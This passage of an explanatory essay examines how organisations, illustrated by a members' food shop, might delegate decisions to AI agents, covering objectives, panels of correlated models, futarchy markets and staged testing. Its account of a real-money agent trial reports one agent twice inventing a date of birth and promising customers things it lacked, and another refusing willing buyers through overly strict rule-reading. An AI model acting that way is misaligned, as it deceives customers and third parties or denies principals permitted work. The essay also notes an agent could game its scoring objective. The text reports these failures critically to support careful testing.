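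Bargaining can sometimes settle the matter. If each delivery household offered £2 a week to one household in each of the other groups in return for keeping the round, the three groups would end up at +2, +2 and −4. All three prefer this to +1, +1 and −5. To bargain like this, a personal agent needs information about how strongly its owner feels. In a second Stanford exercise, in which agents could trade votes for tokens, one agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. Another agent changed sides on the proposal its owner cared about most, with no clear explanation. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew concluded that an agent needs information about what its owner would fight for, what the owner would trade away and which lines the agent must never cross.

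Maximising the total does not protect minorities either. In the last row of the table, both designs approve a change that costs one group £9 a week. Protecting that group requires a separate rule, such as a limit on what any decision may cost a household. For the shop, the members could sensibly vote on the aim and the limits and have one agent pursue that aim in routine decisions, because thousands of price changes a year are too many to vote on, even for agents.

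### A rule trained on people's votes

Members might also find a common aim by experiment. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system at DeepMind to design a money-sharing rule that people would vote for.

Their game had four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then determined each player's share. If the fund is split equally, a coin put in becomes 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so each player gains by keeping coins while the others give.

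The researchers first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to raise a score, to find the sharing rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people tried this rule against rival rules. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulation and repeated the process.

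In the main test, 2,508 people each played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. The third column below shows each rival rule applied to one case. A player with 10 coins gives 5, three players with 2 coins each give both, and the fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rival rule | How it shares the fund | Richer player / each poorer player | Vote for the AI's rule |
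|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 / 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By coins given | 8.0 / 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players gave | 2.5 / 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal versions of the game, it won 47.4 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to share out the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3 per cent of a new group preferred the AI's rule to theirs.

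A method that rewards votes could favour the majority, and one version of the system did. When the researchers trained it with simulated players that only maximised their own returns, instead of ones that imitated people, it produced a rule that gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. The rule based on human data won 57.2 per cent of the vote against this one.

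So the richer player had some protection, but only because the others needed that player's contributions. The shop's delivery households spend too little to hurt the shop by leaving, so a rule trained to win votes could leave them worse off without lowering its score. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities. They also present their work as a way to design policies, which elected people would still put into effect, and reject the idea of an AI government.

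They argued that their method spares researchers from choosing an aim for each problem. This is only partly true, because winning a vote after ten rounds is itself an aim. A rule could win that vote while doing harm that would take years to show.

A later paper, *Deep mechanism design*, helps to explain the results. It reports that when all players start with the same amount, the trained rule pays generous players more than they have earned, presumably so that people learn sooner that giving pays. This rule won more votes than one that returned exactly what each player had earned. When players start with different amounts, paying them according to how many coins they give loses the votes of the poorer majority, and equal sharing discourages the player with the most to give. Other researchers have gone back to learning from individuals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation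 to AI Representatives* describes an online system of personalised agents that represented real people in group deliberations, which for years had been only a thought experiment.

### Turning a mission into an objective

The shop's mission of affordable food and long-term survival leaves a lot unspecified. A new employee would fill in the gaps using common sense and by talking to colleagues. An agent may fill them in differently, so the committee has to write down more than it would for a person.

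The committee starts with the quantities it wants to raise and gives each a weight. These are profit and the amount members save on a standard basket of food, which is included to guard against overcharging. Suppose a new set of prices would raise profit by £1,000 a month and add 60p to the weekly basket. If all 600 households buy one basket a week, this costs them £1,560 a month. The plan loses by £560 if a pound of profit counts the same as a pound saved by members, but wins by £440 if profit counts double. Because the weights can change the decision, the members should approve them rather than leave them to whoever sets up the software.

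Weights are unsuitable for things the shop must never do. If selling food past its use-by date only carries a penalty, a large enough profit will outweigh the penalty. A limit rules out such sales however large the profit.

The time horizon can also reverse a decision. Suppose a price rise brings in an extra £1,000 a month from March to December, and 60 households then fail to renew. If each spent £50 a week and the shop kept 20 per cent of that after paying for the goods, the shop loses £2,600 a month from their departure, while the higher prices bring in only £900 a month from those who stayed. The price rise leaves the shop £10,000 better off after ten months but £13,800 worse off after 24.

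No objective covers every case, so it should state what the agent must do in cases the instructions don't cover. Asking a person is usually safest, but goods such as strawberries may spoil before anybody answers. Buterin recommends deciding in advance which situations an agent may handle alone and which need confirmation from a person, or possibly from an independent model. Schneider used to assume that online communities needed fixed software rules to govern themselves, but in *Constitutional agents for online governance* reluctantly considers combining such rules with an agent's judgment where the rules are unclear.

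A poor objective for the pricing agent would be "increase monthly profit". A better one, to go with the mandate it already has, might read:

- Raise the sum of the shop's profit and members' savings on the standard basket, compared with last year.
- Count both equally. Count profit double while the reserve is below three months' running costs.
- Never charge two households different prices for the same item, sell food past its use-by date, or make a change that adds more than £2 a week to any household's usual shop.
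- Judge every plan by its expected effect over 24 months, including the effect on January renewals.
- If these instructions do not settle a case, leave the price alone and ask the committee. If the food would spoil first, act within the weekly price limit and report it the same day.

With this version, the agent could still exploit the score, for example by cutting the prices of the items in the basket and raising all the others (a later section covers this and other exploits). But the members can see what the agent is weighing and object to it.

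Small differences in wording can also change an agent's decisions. Hall wrote instructions that made an AI model vote like ISS, a firm that advises large investors, and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the best instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of them, but the rate shifted noticeably when he emphasised "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value". The committee can easily run a similar check. Two volunteers each write the objective in their own words, the agent applies both versions to last year's pricing decisions, and the committee looks at the cases where the answers differ. Some differences will come from careless phrasing, which the committee can correct. Others will arise because the volunteers want different things for the shop, and the members should settle those before the agent sets any prices.

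## Ways for agents to reach a decision

An agent with an aim and a mandate still needs a procedure for choosing between options. The simplest is to let one agent decide. An organisation can also put a supervising agent over several others, have a panel of agents vote on the options or score them, or open a market in which traders forecast the result of each option.

| Procedure | Information it uses | Cost | What people can trace afterwards | Typical failure |
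|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | What that agent looks up | One run of a model | Its notes and tool requests | An early mistake that nobody corrects |
| Supervising agent | Reports from several agents | A run for each agent, plus the messages between them | Each report and the final choice | Reports leave out what matters |
| Panel | Separate votes or scores | A run for each member | Every vote or score | Members make the same mistake |
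| Market | What traders know and will bet on | Days of trading and tied-up money | Prices and trades, but few reasons | Prices reflect when an option gets chosen, as well as what it does |

One agent is enough to decide the daily bread order at the members' shop. The other procedures are worth using when a mistake would be expensive or slow to appear.

### Supervisors and approval chains

A supervising agent divides a job among other agents and combines their results. Like the coordinating agent at Skyfall, it makes the final decision. Anthropic later added a supervising agent to Project Vend. But a supervisor often works from summaries, which leave out information.

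*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simple model of this loss. Nine worker agents vote on a yes-or-no question. In the flat version, the supervisor receives all nine votes. In the hierarchy, three leads receive three votes each and pass on only the majority verdict. Suppose the three groups split 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3. Only four of the nine workers are in favour, but two of the three leads report yes, so the hierarchy approves.

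If each worker is wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the paper's formulas give an error rate of 9.9 per cent for the flat version and 12.0 per cent for the hierarchy. The difference disappears if each lead passes on the number of votes in favour. A committee that sets up a supervising agent should therefore have the other agents report both their verdict and how close each decision was.

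Some organisations use a chain in which every agent must approve. The economists Sah and Stiglitz showed that such chains stop more bad proposals but also lose more good ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply their analysis to AI. One of their illustrations uses agents that approve 80 per cent of good proposals and 25 per cent of bad ones. If five such agents err independently, the rules compare as follows:

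| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 80% | 25% |
| All five must approve | 33% | 0.1% |
| Three of five must approve | 94% | 10% |
| Any one can approve | Nearly 100% | 76% |

The best rule depends on which mistake would do more harm. The shop might require all five agents to approve a payment to an unknown supplier, but let any one agent withdraw food that may be unsafe.

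Li and Hai tested this on 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions and computer code. Choosing the number of approvals according to how bad each kind of mistake is, instead of always using a majority, cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes cut it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering which mistake is worse, so the shop's committee should decide that before it decides how many agents to use.

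### Scoring the options

Question-Option-Criteria (QOC) records why an option won, which a yes-or-no vote does not. Researchers in human-computer interaction devised the method to document the reasons behind designs, and *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) adapts it for DAOs.

The participants first write down a question and the possible answers. They then list the criteria for judging the answers and give each criterion a weight. The weights can add up to 100. Next they score every answer from 0 to 100 on each criterion. They multiply each score by the weight of its criterion, add up the results for each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

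Suppose the shop asks where to buy its vegetables this winter. The members have set the weights, and the buying agent supplies the scores:

| Option | Price (weight 40) | Reliable delivery (35) | Freshness (25) | Total ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present wholesaler | 80 | 70 | 40 | 66.5 |
| Local farm | 50 | 50 | 95 | 61.3 |
| Half from each | 65 | 85 | 65 | 72.0 |

For the last option, the sum is 40 × 65 + 35 × 85 + 25 × 65, or 7,200. Buying half from each wins because one supplier can cover for the other. The farmer can also see that he lost on price and reliability, and can return with a better offer.

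The result depends on the weights. With a weight of 60 for price and 20 for each of the other criteria, the wholesaler wins 70 to 69. The committee should try a few reasonable sets of weights and treat the choice as undecided if the winner changes. It should also remove any option that breaks one of the shop's fixed limits before scoring. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, such as freshness and shelf life, that quality is counted twice.

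When several people or agents take part, Jansen and Verdot average their weights and scores. They also suggest discounting scores that are far from the average, to guard against manipulation. However, this would also discount an unusual score from the one participant who knows that the farm's van has broken down.

They propose introducing the method in three stages:

- People score each proposal against fixed criteria, and their voting power determines how much their scores count.
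- AI agents, each set up to represent a group such as users or experts, do the scoring. People see the result and make the decision.
- The agents' total becomes the decision, with no human review.

Jansen and Verdot propose these stages but report no live trial of any of them. They built a program that applies the method to past votes and ran it on 102 decisions of an organisation called PowerDAO, using three OpenAI models. GPT-4-mini's choices matched the DAO's on 66.7 per cent of the decisions, GPT-5-mini's on 54.9 per cent and GPT-5's on about 52 per cent.

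These results are weak, because the DAO had approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with it 68.6 per cent of the time, more than any of the models did. Jansen and Verdot point out that GPT-5 was the most cautious and did best if approving a proposal that the DAO rejected counts as ten times worse than the opposite mistake. GPT-5's weighted errors then total 76, against 214 for GPT-4-mini, but a program that rejected everything would have totalled only 70. Agreement is also a doubtful standard, since nobody knows whether the DAO's own decisions were good. The clearest benefit of the method so far is its record of reasons, which is useful whoever does the scoring.

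### Why copies of one model make a weak panel

The case for letting a panel decide by majority vote goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least three of them are right about 84 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent at a fifth of the cost.

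Copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes, including repeated votes by the same model with some randomness in its answers. They estimated the correlation between the judgments behind the votes, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide. The median was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model, and a majority of three runs did almost no better than a single run. The median was about 0.6 for openly available models from different families.

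A correlation of 0.6 still severely limits a panel's accuracy. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error rate of an infinitely large panel is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*), where *p* is each agent's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 0.7 and *ρ* at 0.6, such a panel is wrong 25 per cent of the time, and adding agents never makes a panel as accurate as five independent agents.

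Panels of real models show the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions.

| Test | Majority of the panel | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
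| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time on the first set. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9 per cent of the items. On the legal questions, at least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer in 87 per cent of cases on average.

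Comparing a panel with the best single model is a little unfair, because nobody knows which model is best until after the test. Kohli's nine judges averaged about 68 per cent on the first set, so the panel beat a judge picked at random. A panel protects an organisation from relying on a poor model, but is much less useful for correcting a good model's errors.

Using models from different companies in a panel helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies, so panels may become less useful as models improve.

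Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case that matters most for oversight, where two models accept the same false claim. Using readings of the models' internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models, shared acceptance rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered more than its family.

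One suggested check can reveal errors that agents share, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a committee is comparing a farm's prices with a wholesaler's. It asks two agents, separately, whether the farm is cheaper and whether it is more expensive. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share at least one error, because the farm can't be both. The check misses agents that are wrong consistently. For example, two agents that read the same out-of-date price list might both wrongly say that the farm is cheaper and that it is not more expensive.

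An organisation that has past cases with known answers can use a more direct test from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which is to count how often every member of the panel is wrong at once. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2 per cent of one set of mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers, including voting, could be right on more than 94.8 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on just 17 problems, but it shows that checking models two at a time can miss failures that the whole panel shares.

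The shop would probably gain more from giving each panellist different information than from adding more models. One agent could read the accounts, another could read members' complaints, and a volunteer could ring the farm.

### Voting on aims and betting on results

A market collects information by paying people who turn out to be right. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. He summarises it as "we would vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Hanson's *Futarchy* describes a government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, to be calculated after the fact. When prices in a betting market clearly indicate that a proposed policy would raise that measure, the policy becomes law.

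Hanson's case assumes that democracies often adopt bad policies that informed people could have warned them against, that it is fairly easy to tell afterwards whether a country has done well, and that betting markets are good at collecting what people know, because those who bet without knowledge lose money and eventually stop. As evidence, he cites markets that predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than official forecasts did, and American elections better than opinion polls did.

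A futarchy needs a forecast for each choice to compare a policy with its alternative. Hanson gets these forecasts from bets that the market cancels if their condition is not met. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) described a version with one market for accepting the policy and another for rejecting it. After the decision, the organisers reverse all trades in the market for the option that was not chosen. Traders in the other market later receive a payment that depends on the measure of success.

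Suppose the shop's members choose next January's renewals as their measure, and the committee proposes to open on Sundays. If traders forecast 560 renewals with Sunday opening and 540 without it, the shop opens on Sundays. An AI agent could take part without a vote by trading on its own forecast, though it would need money to trade.

### A decision at MetaDAO

MetaDAO, a DAO on the blockchain Solana, has used such markets to make its decisions. Its measure of success is the price of its own token, META. As Alea Research notes, this settles the "vote on values" half of futarchy in advance, so members only bet. A decision goes through these steps:

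1. Someone submits a proposal and supplies enough money and tokens for trading to start.
2. A program opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in META. A trader who deposits $100 gets 100 pass dollars and 100 fail dollars, each usable only in its own market.
3. Trading usually lasts three days. Traders who think the proposal would make META more valuable buy it with pass dollars, and those who think it would do harm sell in the same market.
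4. The program calculates the average price in each market over the whole period. It limits how fast the price it counts can move, so a brief burst of buying has little effect.
5. The proposal passes if the average pass price exceeds the average fail price by a set margin, such as 3 per cent. If META averages $50 in the fail market, it must average at least $51.50 in the pass market. The program then cancels the trades in the losing market.

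Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* describes a MetaDAO proposal to build a product called Futard.io. The proposal traded for three days and failed because the pass price did not finish at least 3 per cent above the fail price. The account also explains that MetaDAO needs a fail market because the ordinary price of META already reflects the chance that the proposal will pass, so comparing that price with the pass price would understate the proposal's effect.

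Futarchy is attractive because a trader can profit from a decision that voters would resist. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a hypothetical DAO whose reward payments are draining its treasury. Holders who receive the rewards would vote against cutting them by 70 per cent, but a trader who expects the cut to raise the token's price can make money by backing it.

MetaDAO was still operating in April 2026, when its tokens were worth about $57–59 million in total, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. It earns income from trading, so it has avoided the lack of revenue that closed many voting tools. Its survival is evidence that people will use such a market, but not that its decisions were good. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) names Butter as another project that has built futarchy for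 DAOs, and warns that a few people may choose a market's exact design even when the members have voted to use one.

There is little evidence on AI traders. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains, found only isolated studies of AI taking part in governance. The findings on panels are a reason for caution, because a market corrects a mistake only if some traders see it and bet against it. A hundred trading agents running on one model would probably all make the same mistake and push the price in the wrong direction.

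### Why the prices can mislead

The main objection to futarchy is that a bet on a policy pays out only if someone adopts it, and the cases where that happens may differ from the rest. Suppose firms are worth 120 when demand for their products is strong and 80 when it is weak, and a policy always lowers a firm's value by 5. Firms tend to adopt the policy when demand is strong, so demand is strong in 80 per cent of adoptions but only 30 per cent of rejections.

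| | Value if demand is strong | Value if demand is weak | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 115 | 75 | 0.8 × 115 + 0.2 × 75 = 107 |
| Reject | 120 | 80 | 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 80 = 92 |

The market prices adoption 15 higher, although the policy makes every firm 5 worse off, because the difference in demand adds 20 to the gap and the policy takes away 5. The traders have made no mistake, and anyone who priced adoption at its true effect would lose money. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues more generally that a conditional forecast gives the outcome to expect if one observes a decision, which may differ from the outcome the decision would cause.

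Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, tested one of Dynomight's examples. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* treats the test as a trial of futarchy, and Hanson describes the set-up in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which kind coin B is. Bailey then flips the coin with the higher market price and cancels the bets on the other.

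Before the announcement, traders priced coin B well above coin A, although A was the better coin to flip. This made sense because Bailey would flip B only if it turned out to be the heads coin. The prices were correct by the close, so the early error did not lead to a bad choice. Dynomight also described a version in which, each day, there is a one in 30 chance that the markets close and an equal chance that the truth about B is announced. The correct price for a bet on B is then 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. If the markets close before the announcement, Bailey flips B, the worse coin.

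### Hanson's reply and the use of chance

Hanson accepts both calculations. He had discussed the problem, which he calls decision selection bias, in a 1999 talk. He replies that it arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and somebody uses that information to decide. In *Decision Selection Bias* he recommends letting the market make the decision, or letting the decision-makers trade so that prices reflect what they know. He also advises the organisers to announce exactly when the decision will happen. If they can't fix a date, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

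In the example of the firms, suppose the managers know whether demand is strong or weak and trade on it. If demand is strong, the price for adoption moves to 115 and the price for rejection to 120. If demand is weak, the prices are 75 and 80. The market rejects the policy in both cases because the price for rejection is higher.

This works when the people who know about demand can trade enough to move both prices. It is less reassuring when each trader knows only a little. If traders believe that firms adopt the policy in good times, those who have heard good news will buy in the adoption market, where their bets are more likely to count. Their buying makes adoption more likely in good times, which makes the belief true. MetaDAO's fixed trading period and automatic decision follow much of Hanson's advice, but news that arrives during the three days can still affect both the value of META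 and the result.

Hanson also argues, in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, that good traders use what they know about causes rather than just follow correlations. One reader gave the counterexample of a market on whether Tesla should dismiss Elon Musk. Even if his departure would help the company, a dismissal might signal that an enemy had taken control of it, so the price after a dismissal would be low. Knowing about causes does not help a trader here, because the bet's payoff depends on everything that comes with the dismissal.

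As a remedy, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept, which is usually cheaper than adopting policies at random. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms would adopt the harmful policy and a lottery stops 25 of them. Demand is strong for 80 per cent of the firms in each group, those stopped and those that go ahead. The 25 that are stopped are worth 112 on average and the 475 that go ahead are worth 107, so the true effect of the policy is a loss of 5.

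This would barely change the price in the ordinary rejection market. The market now covers 525 firms, of which only 25 were stopped by chance, so its price rises from 92 to 93. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether traders would need to bet specifically on the random cases, and in this example they would. But most of those bets would be cancelled. A trader who could make £10 on a £100 stake would expect only 50p if the organisers cancelled the bet 95 per cent of the time, so few traders would bother to correct a wrong price.

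Rare payouts also make manipulation cheap. If a supplier could secure a £10,000 contract by distorting the price, and its bets counted only in the 5 per cent of cases where the lottery stopped the deal, it could risk losing £190,000 on those bets and still expect to break even. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes other ways for a proposer to raise the pass price without adding value, and concludes that people must review proposals before they reach the market.

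Markets are also harder to use in a small organisation. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* list thin markets, those with few traders, as a potential problem, and most of the shop's 600 households would never place a bet. If the shop accepted four major proposals a year, the lottery would stop about one every five years. The committee would do better to ask members for forecasts, record them, and check over time whose come true.

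## Testing agents before they get real authority

An organisation can learn a good deal about an agent before the agent's decisions take effect. The cheapest test is a backtest, which gives the agent past decisions whose results are already known. The agent can then work alongside the people who currently make the decisions, without any authority itself. If that goes well, it gets a small budget for a limited time, and wider authority only after that. Mistakes do more damage at each stage, so it is better to find them early.

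A test also needs a baseline to compare the agent with. The usual baselines are doing nothing, following a simple fixed rule, and keeping the current human process.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Compare the agent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | How the agent decides across hundreds of past cases | The results of choices nobody made | A fixed rule on the same cases, and the original decisions |
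| Running beside people, without power | Whether it copes with late, missing or contradictory information | How suppliers and customers would react to it | What people decide without seeing its answer |
| Small trial with real money | Actual sales, costs and complaints | Slow effects and rare disasters | Doing nothing, and similar decisions that people still make |
| Wider authority | Effects that appear only at full scale | How people would have done, unless they keep some of the work | The part that people still run |

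### Testing the bread order

Suppose volunteers at the members' shop have ordered the bread for a year and recorded how much sold, and the buying agent has not yet been allowed to take over. If they ordered 100 loaves one day and sold 84, the committee can work out that an order of 90 would have left six. But if all 100 had sold by noon, nobody knows whether 110 would have sold. The backtest can score the agent properly only on days when some bread was left over, and those were probably the quieter days.

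A fixed rule might be to order what sold on the same weekday last week, plus five loaves. Suppose waste and missed sales on the days the committee can score cost £75 a week under the volunteers, £60 under the agent and £58 under the rule. The agent beats the volunteers, but the shop should use the rule, which also costs nothing to run and can't misread an email.

If the agent had won, it would next spend two months writing down an order each evening before the volunteer placed hers, with neither seeing the other's figure. The agent couldn't benefit from hindsight, and it would have to cope when the bakery's price list failed to arrive. The committee would read the cases where the two orders differed by more than ten loaves. To learn whether the bakery would try to talk the agent into a worse deal, the committee would have to let the agent place some real orders, because until then the bakery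 would have dealt only with a person.

### DAO-AI and the easy votes

Capponi and colleagues backtested their AI voter, DAO-AI, on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. Its choice matched the final result 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter among those who had voted at least five times.

Most of these votes were easy to predict. In three-quarters of them, the winning option had at least 98 per cent of the voting power. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had 60 per cent or less, the agent's agreement fell to 54.2 per cent. On contested votes with two options it was 58.1 per cent, where random guessing would get about half right. The agent's choice on these close votes matched 66.8 per cent of voters on average but only 45.3 per cent of the voting power, so it tended to side with the many small holders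 against the few large ones. DAOs would disagree about whether that is desirable, and they could not resolve the question by measuring agreement rates.

An agent that approved everything would also have scored well. The paper gives no figure for this, but one of its tables labels 2,913 of the proposals "change" and 469 "no change". If the labels describe what the DAOs decided, an agent that always backed change would have matched 86.1 per cent of the results. A note to the table defines the labels by what the proposal asks for, so this estimate could be off, but the agreement rates fit better if the labels describe decisions. On two-option votes, DAO-AI matched the result 99.1 per cent of the time when the label was "change" and 63.7 per cent when it was "no change", as one would expect of an agent that leans towards approval.

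On that reading, DAO-AI made about 250 errors where blanket approval would have made 469. This is better than the PowerDAO backtest, in which approving everything beat all three models. But the 92.5 per cent figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because the improvement over blanket approval is only about six percentage points.

The comparison with human voters is the least useful of the three. Being on the losing side of a vote does not make a voter wrong. An agent that always agreed with the result would never change an outcome, so it can only improve decisions through the votes where it disagrees.

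### What the agent could see

A backtest is fair only if the agent sees what a voter could have seen at the time. In its main test, DAO-AI had access to the votes cast up to the last stage of voting. Its instructions were to use them "only as a data point", but a program that copied the leading option at that stage would have been right nearly every time.

Capponi and colleagues tested how much the running tally mattered by rerunning the agent with only the information available when each proposal appeared, such as its text, the proposer's reputation and similar earlier proposals. The agent changed its choice on 134 proposals, but agreement fell only to 91.7 per cent, so the tally explains very little of the overall score.

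Other information from after the votes may have leaked into the test. The instructions restricted forum comments to those posted before voting ended but set no such limit on market data. The market-data tool collected prices from three days before to three days after each proposal. The underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, may also have learned the results of some older votes from its training text. An organisation that wants a cleaner backtest can use decisions made after the model's training ended and remove all information dated after each decision.

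### Why the price test could hardly fail

Capponi and colleagues also looked at the price of each DAO's token after the votes. They report that prices rose after 46 to 52 per cent of the choices the agent backed, depending on the type of proposal, and after 46 to 48 per cent of those the DAOs adopted. They conclude that the agent's voting is "economically valid". Their ranges omit one row of their table, for the 71 proposals with several options and no change, where the figure was 32 per cent for the agent and 47 per cent for the DAOs.

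The other figures are close because the two sets contain nearly the same decisions. Suppose DAOs adopted 1,000 changes by two-option votes, and the price rose after 457 of them. At its rate of agreement, the agent would have backed 991 and opposed nine. Its success rate would be 46.1 per cent (457 out of 991) if the price fell after all nine changes it opposed, and 45.2 per cent (448 out of 991) if the price rose after all nine. These are the best and worst possible results, and they differ by less than one percentage point, so the comparison is a weak test of the agent's judgment.

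The agent's judgment could show in the 250 or so disagreements, but the price is a flawed measure there for a different reason. When the agent backed a change that the DAO rejected, the later price followed the rejection, and nobody knows what it would have been after approval. Capponi and colleagues call their work preliminary and plan a later study to estimate the economic benefit of using such agents.

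### Fifteen real businesses

A trial with real money at least produces the results of the agent's own choices. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs started MMM-Bench (short for "Make Me a Million"), in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each had to invent and run five businesses. The trial lasted 77 hours. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and a way to take payments.

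*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) sets out the rules the agents had to follow. They could not write to strangers uninvited or rely on human help. They had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. None of the 15 businesses made a profit. The table combines Faisal's revenue figures with the losses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and its last row shows the result of doing nothing.

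| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |
| Leaving the money in the bank | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It put about $65 per business into advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and sent 21 requests for human help. It also turned away willing buyers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule very strictly. According to Andon Labs, Astra acted this way because it had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. That calculation was correct, and Astra would have had a better financial result if it had done nothing at all.

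An agent can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, relays Andon Labs' remark that Astra based its conclusion more on pessimism than on data. An agent that stays idle out of pessimism will also stay idle when there is money to be made. A trial can detect this if it includes some decisions where doing nothing is clearly harmful. The bread order is one, since an agent that orders nothing leaves the shelf empty by nine in the morning.

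Fable lost money because it paid too much for each customer. Judging by its revenue and losses, it spent about $1,711 to make 11 sales, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. All the sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,642 in revenue, still slightly less than Fable spent, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

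A longer trial could change the ranking, because building a website is mostly a one-off cost and customers may come back. An agent that spends $150 on setting up and then earns $40 a week after advertising would be well behind an idle agent after three days but ahead of it after four weeks. Fable's best prospect was probably its reports on energy rules, which made four sales, because builders need a new report for each permit. Its funeral programmes brought in more money from two sales, but few of those customers will need another soon, and its business called Santa Picked Up is unlikely to sell much after Christmas. If each new customer keeps costing more to win than they spend, a longer trial will only increase the loss. Luck could also account for part of the ranking, since there were only five businesses per model.

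The trial revealed conduct that a backtest would probably have missed. When a sign-up form asked for a date of birth, Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to enter a false one. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have. A committee could reasonably prefer the agent that came second to the one that came first, or an agent that asks for help 21 times to one that never does. But it should decide how much such conduct matters before it sees the profits.

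### Costs the trial leaves out

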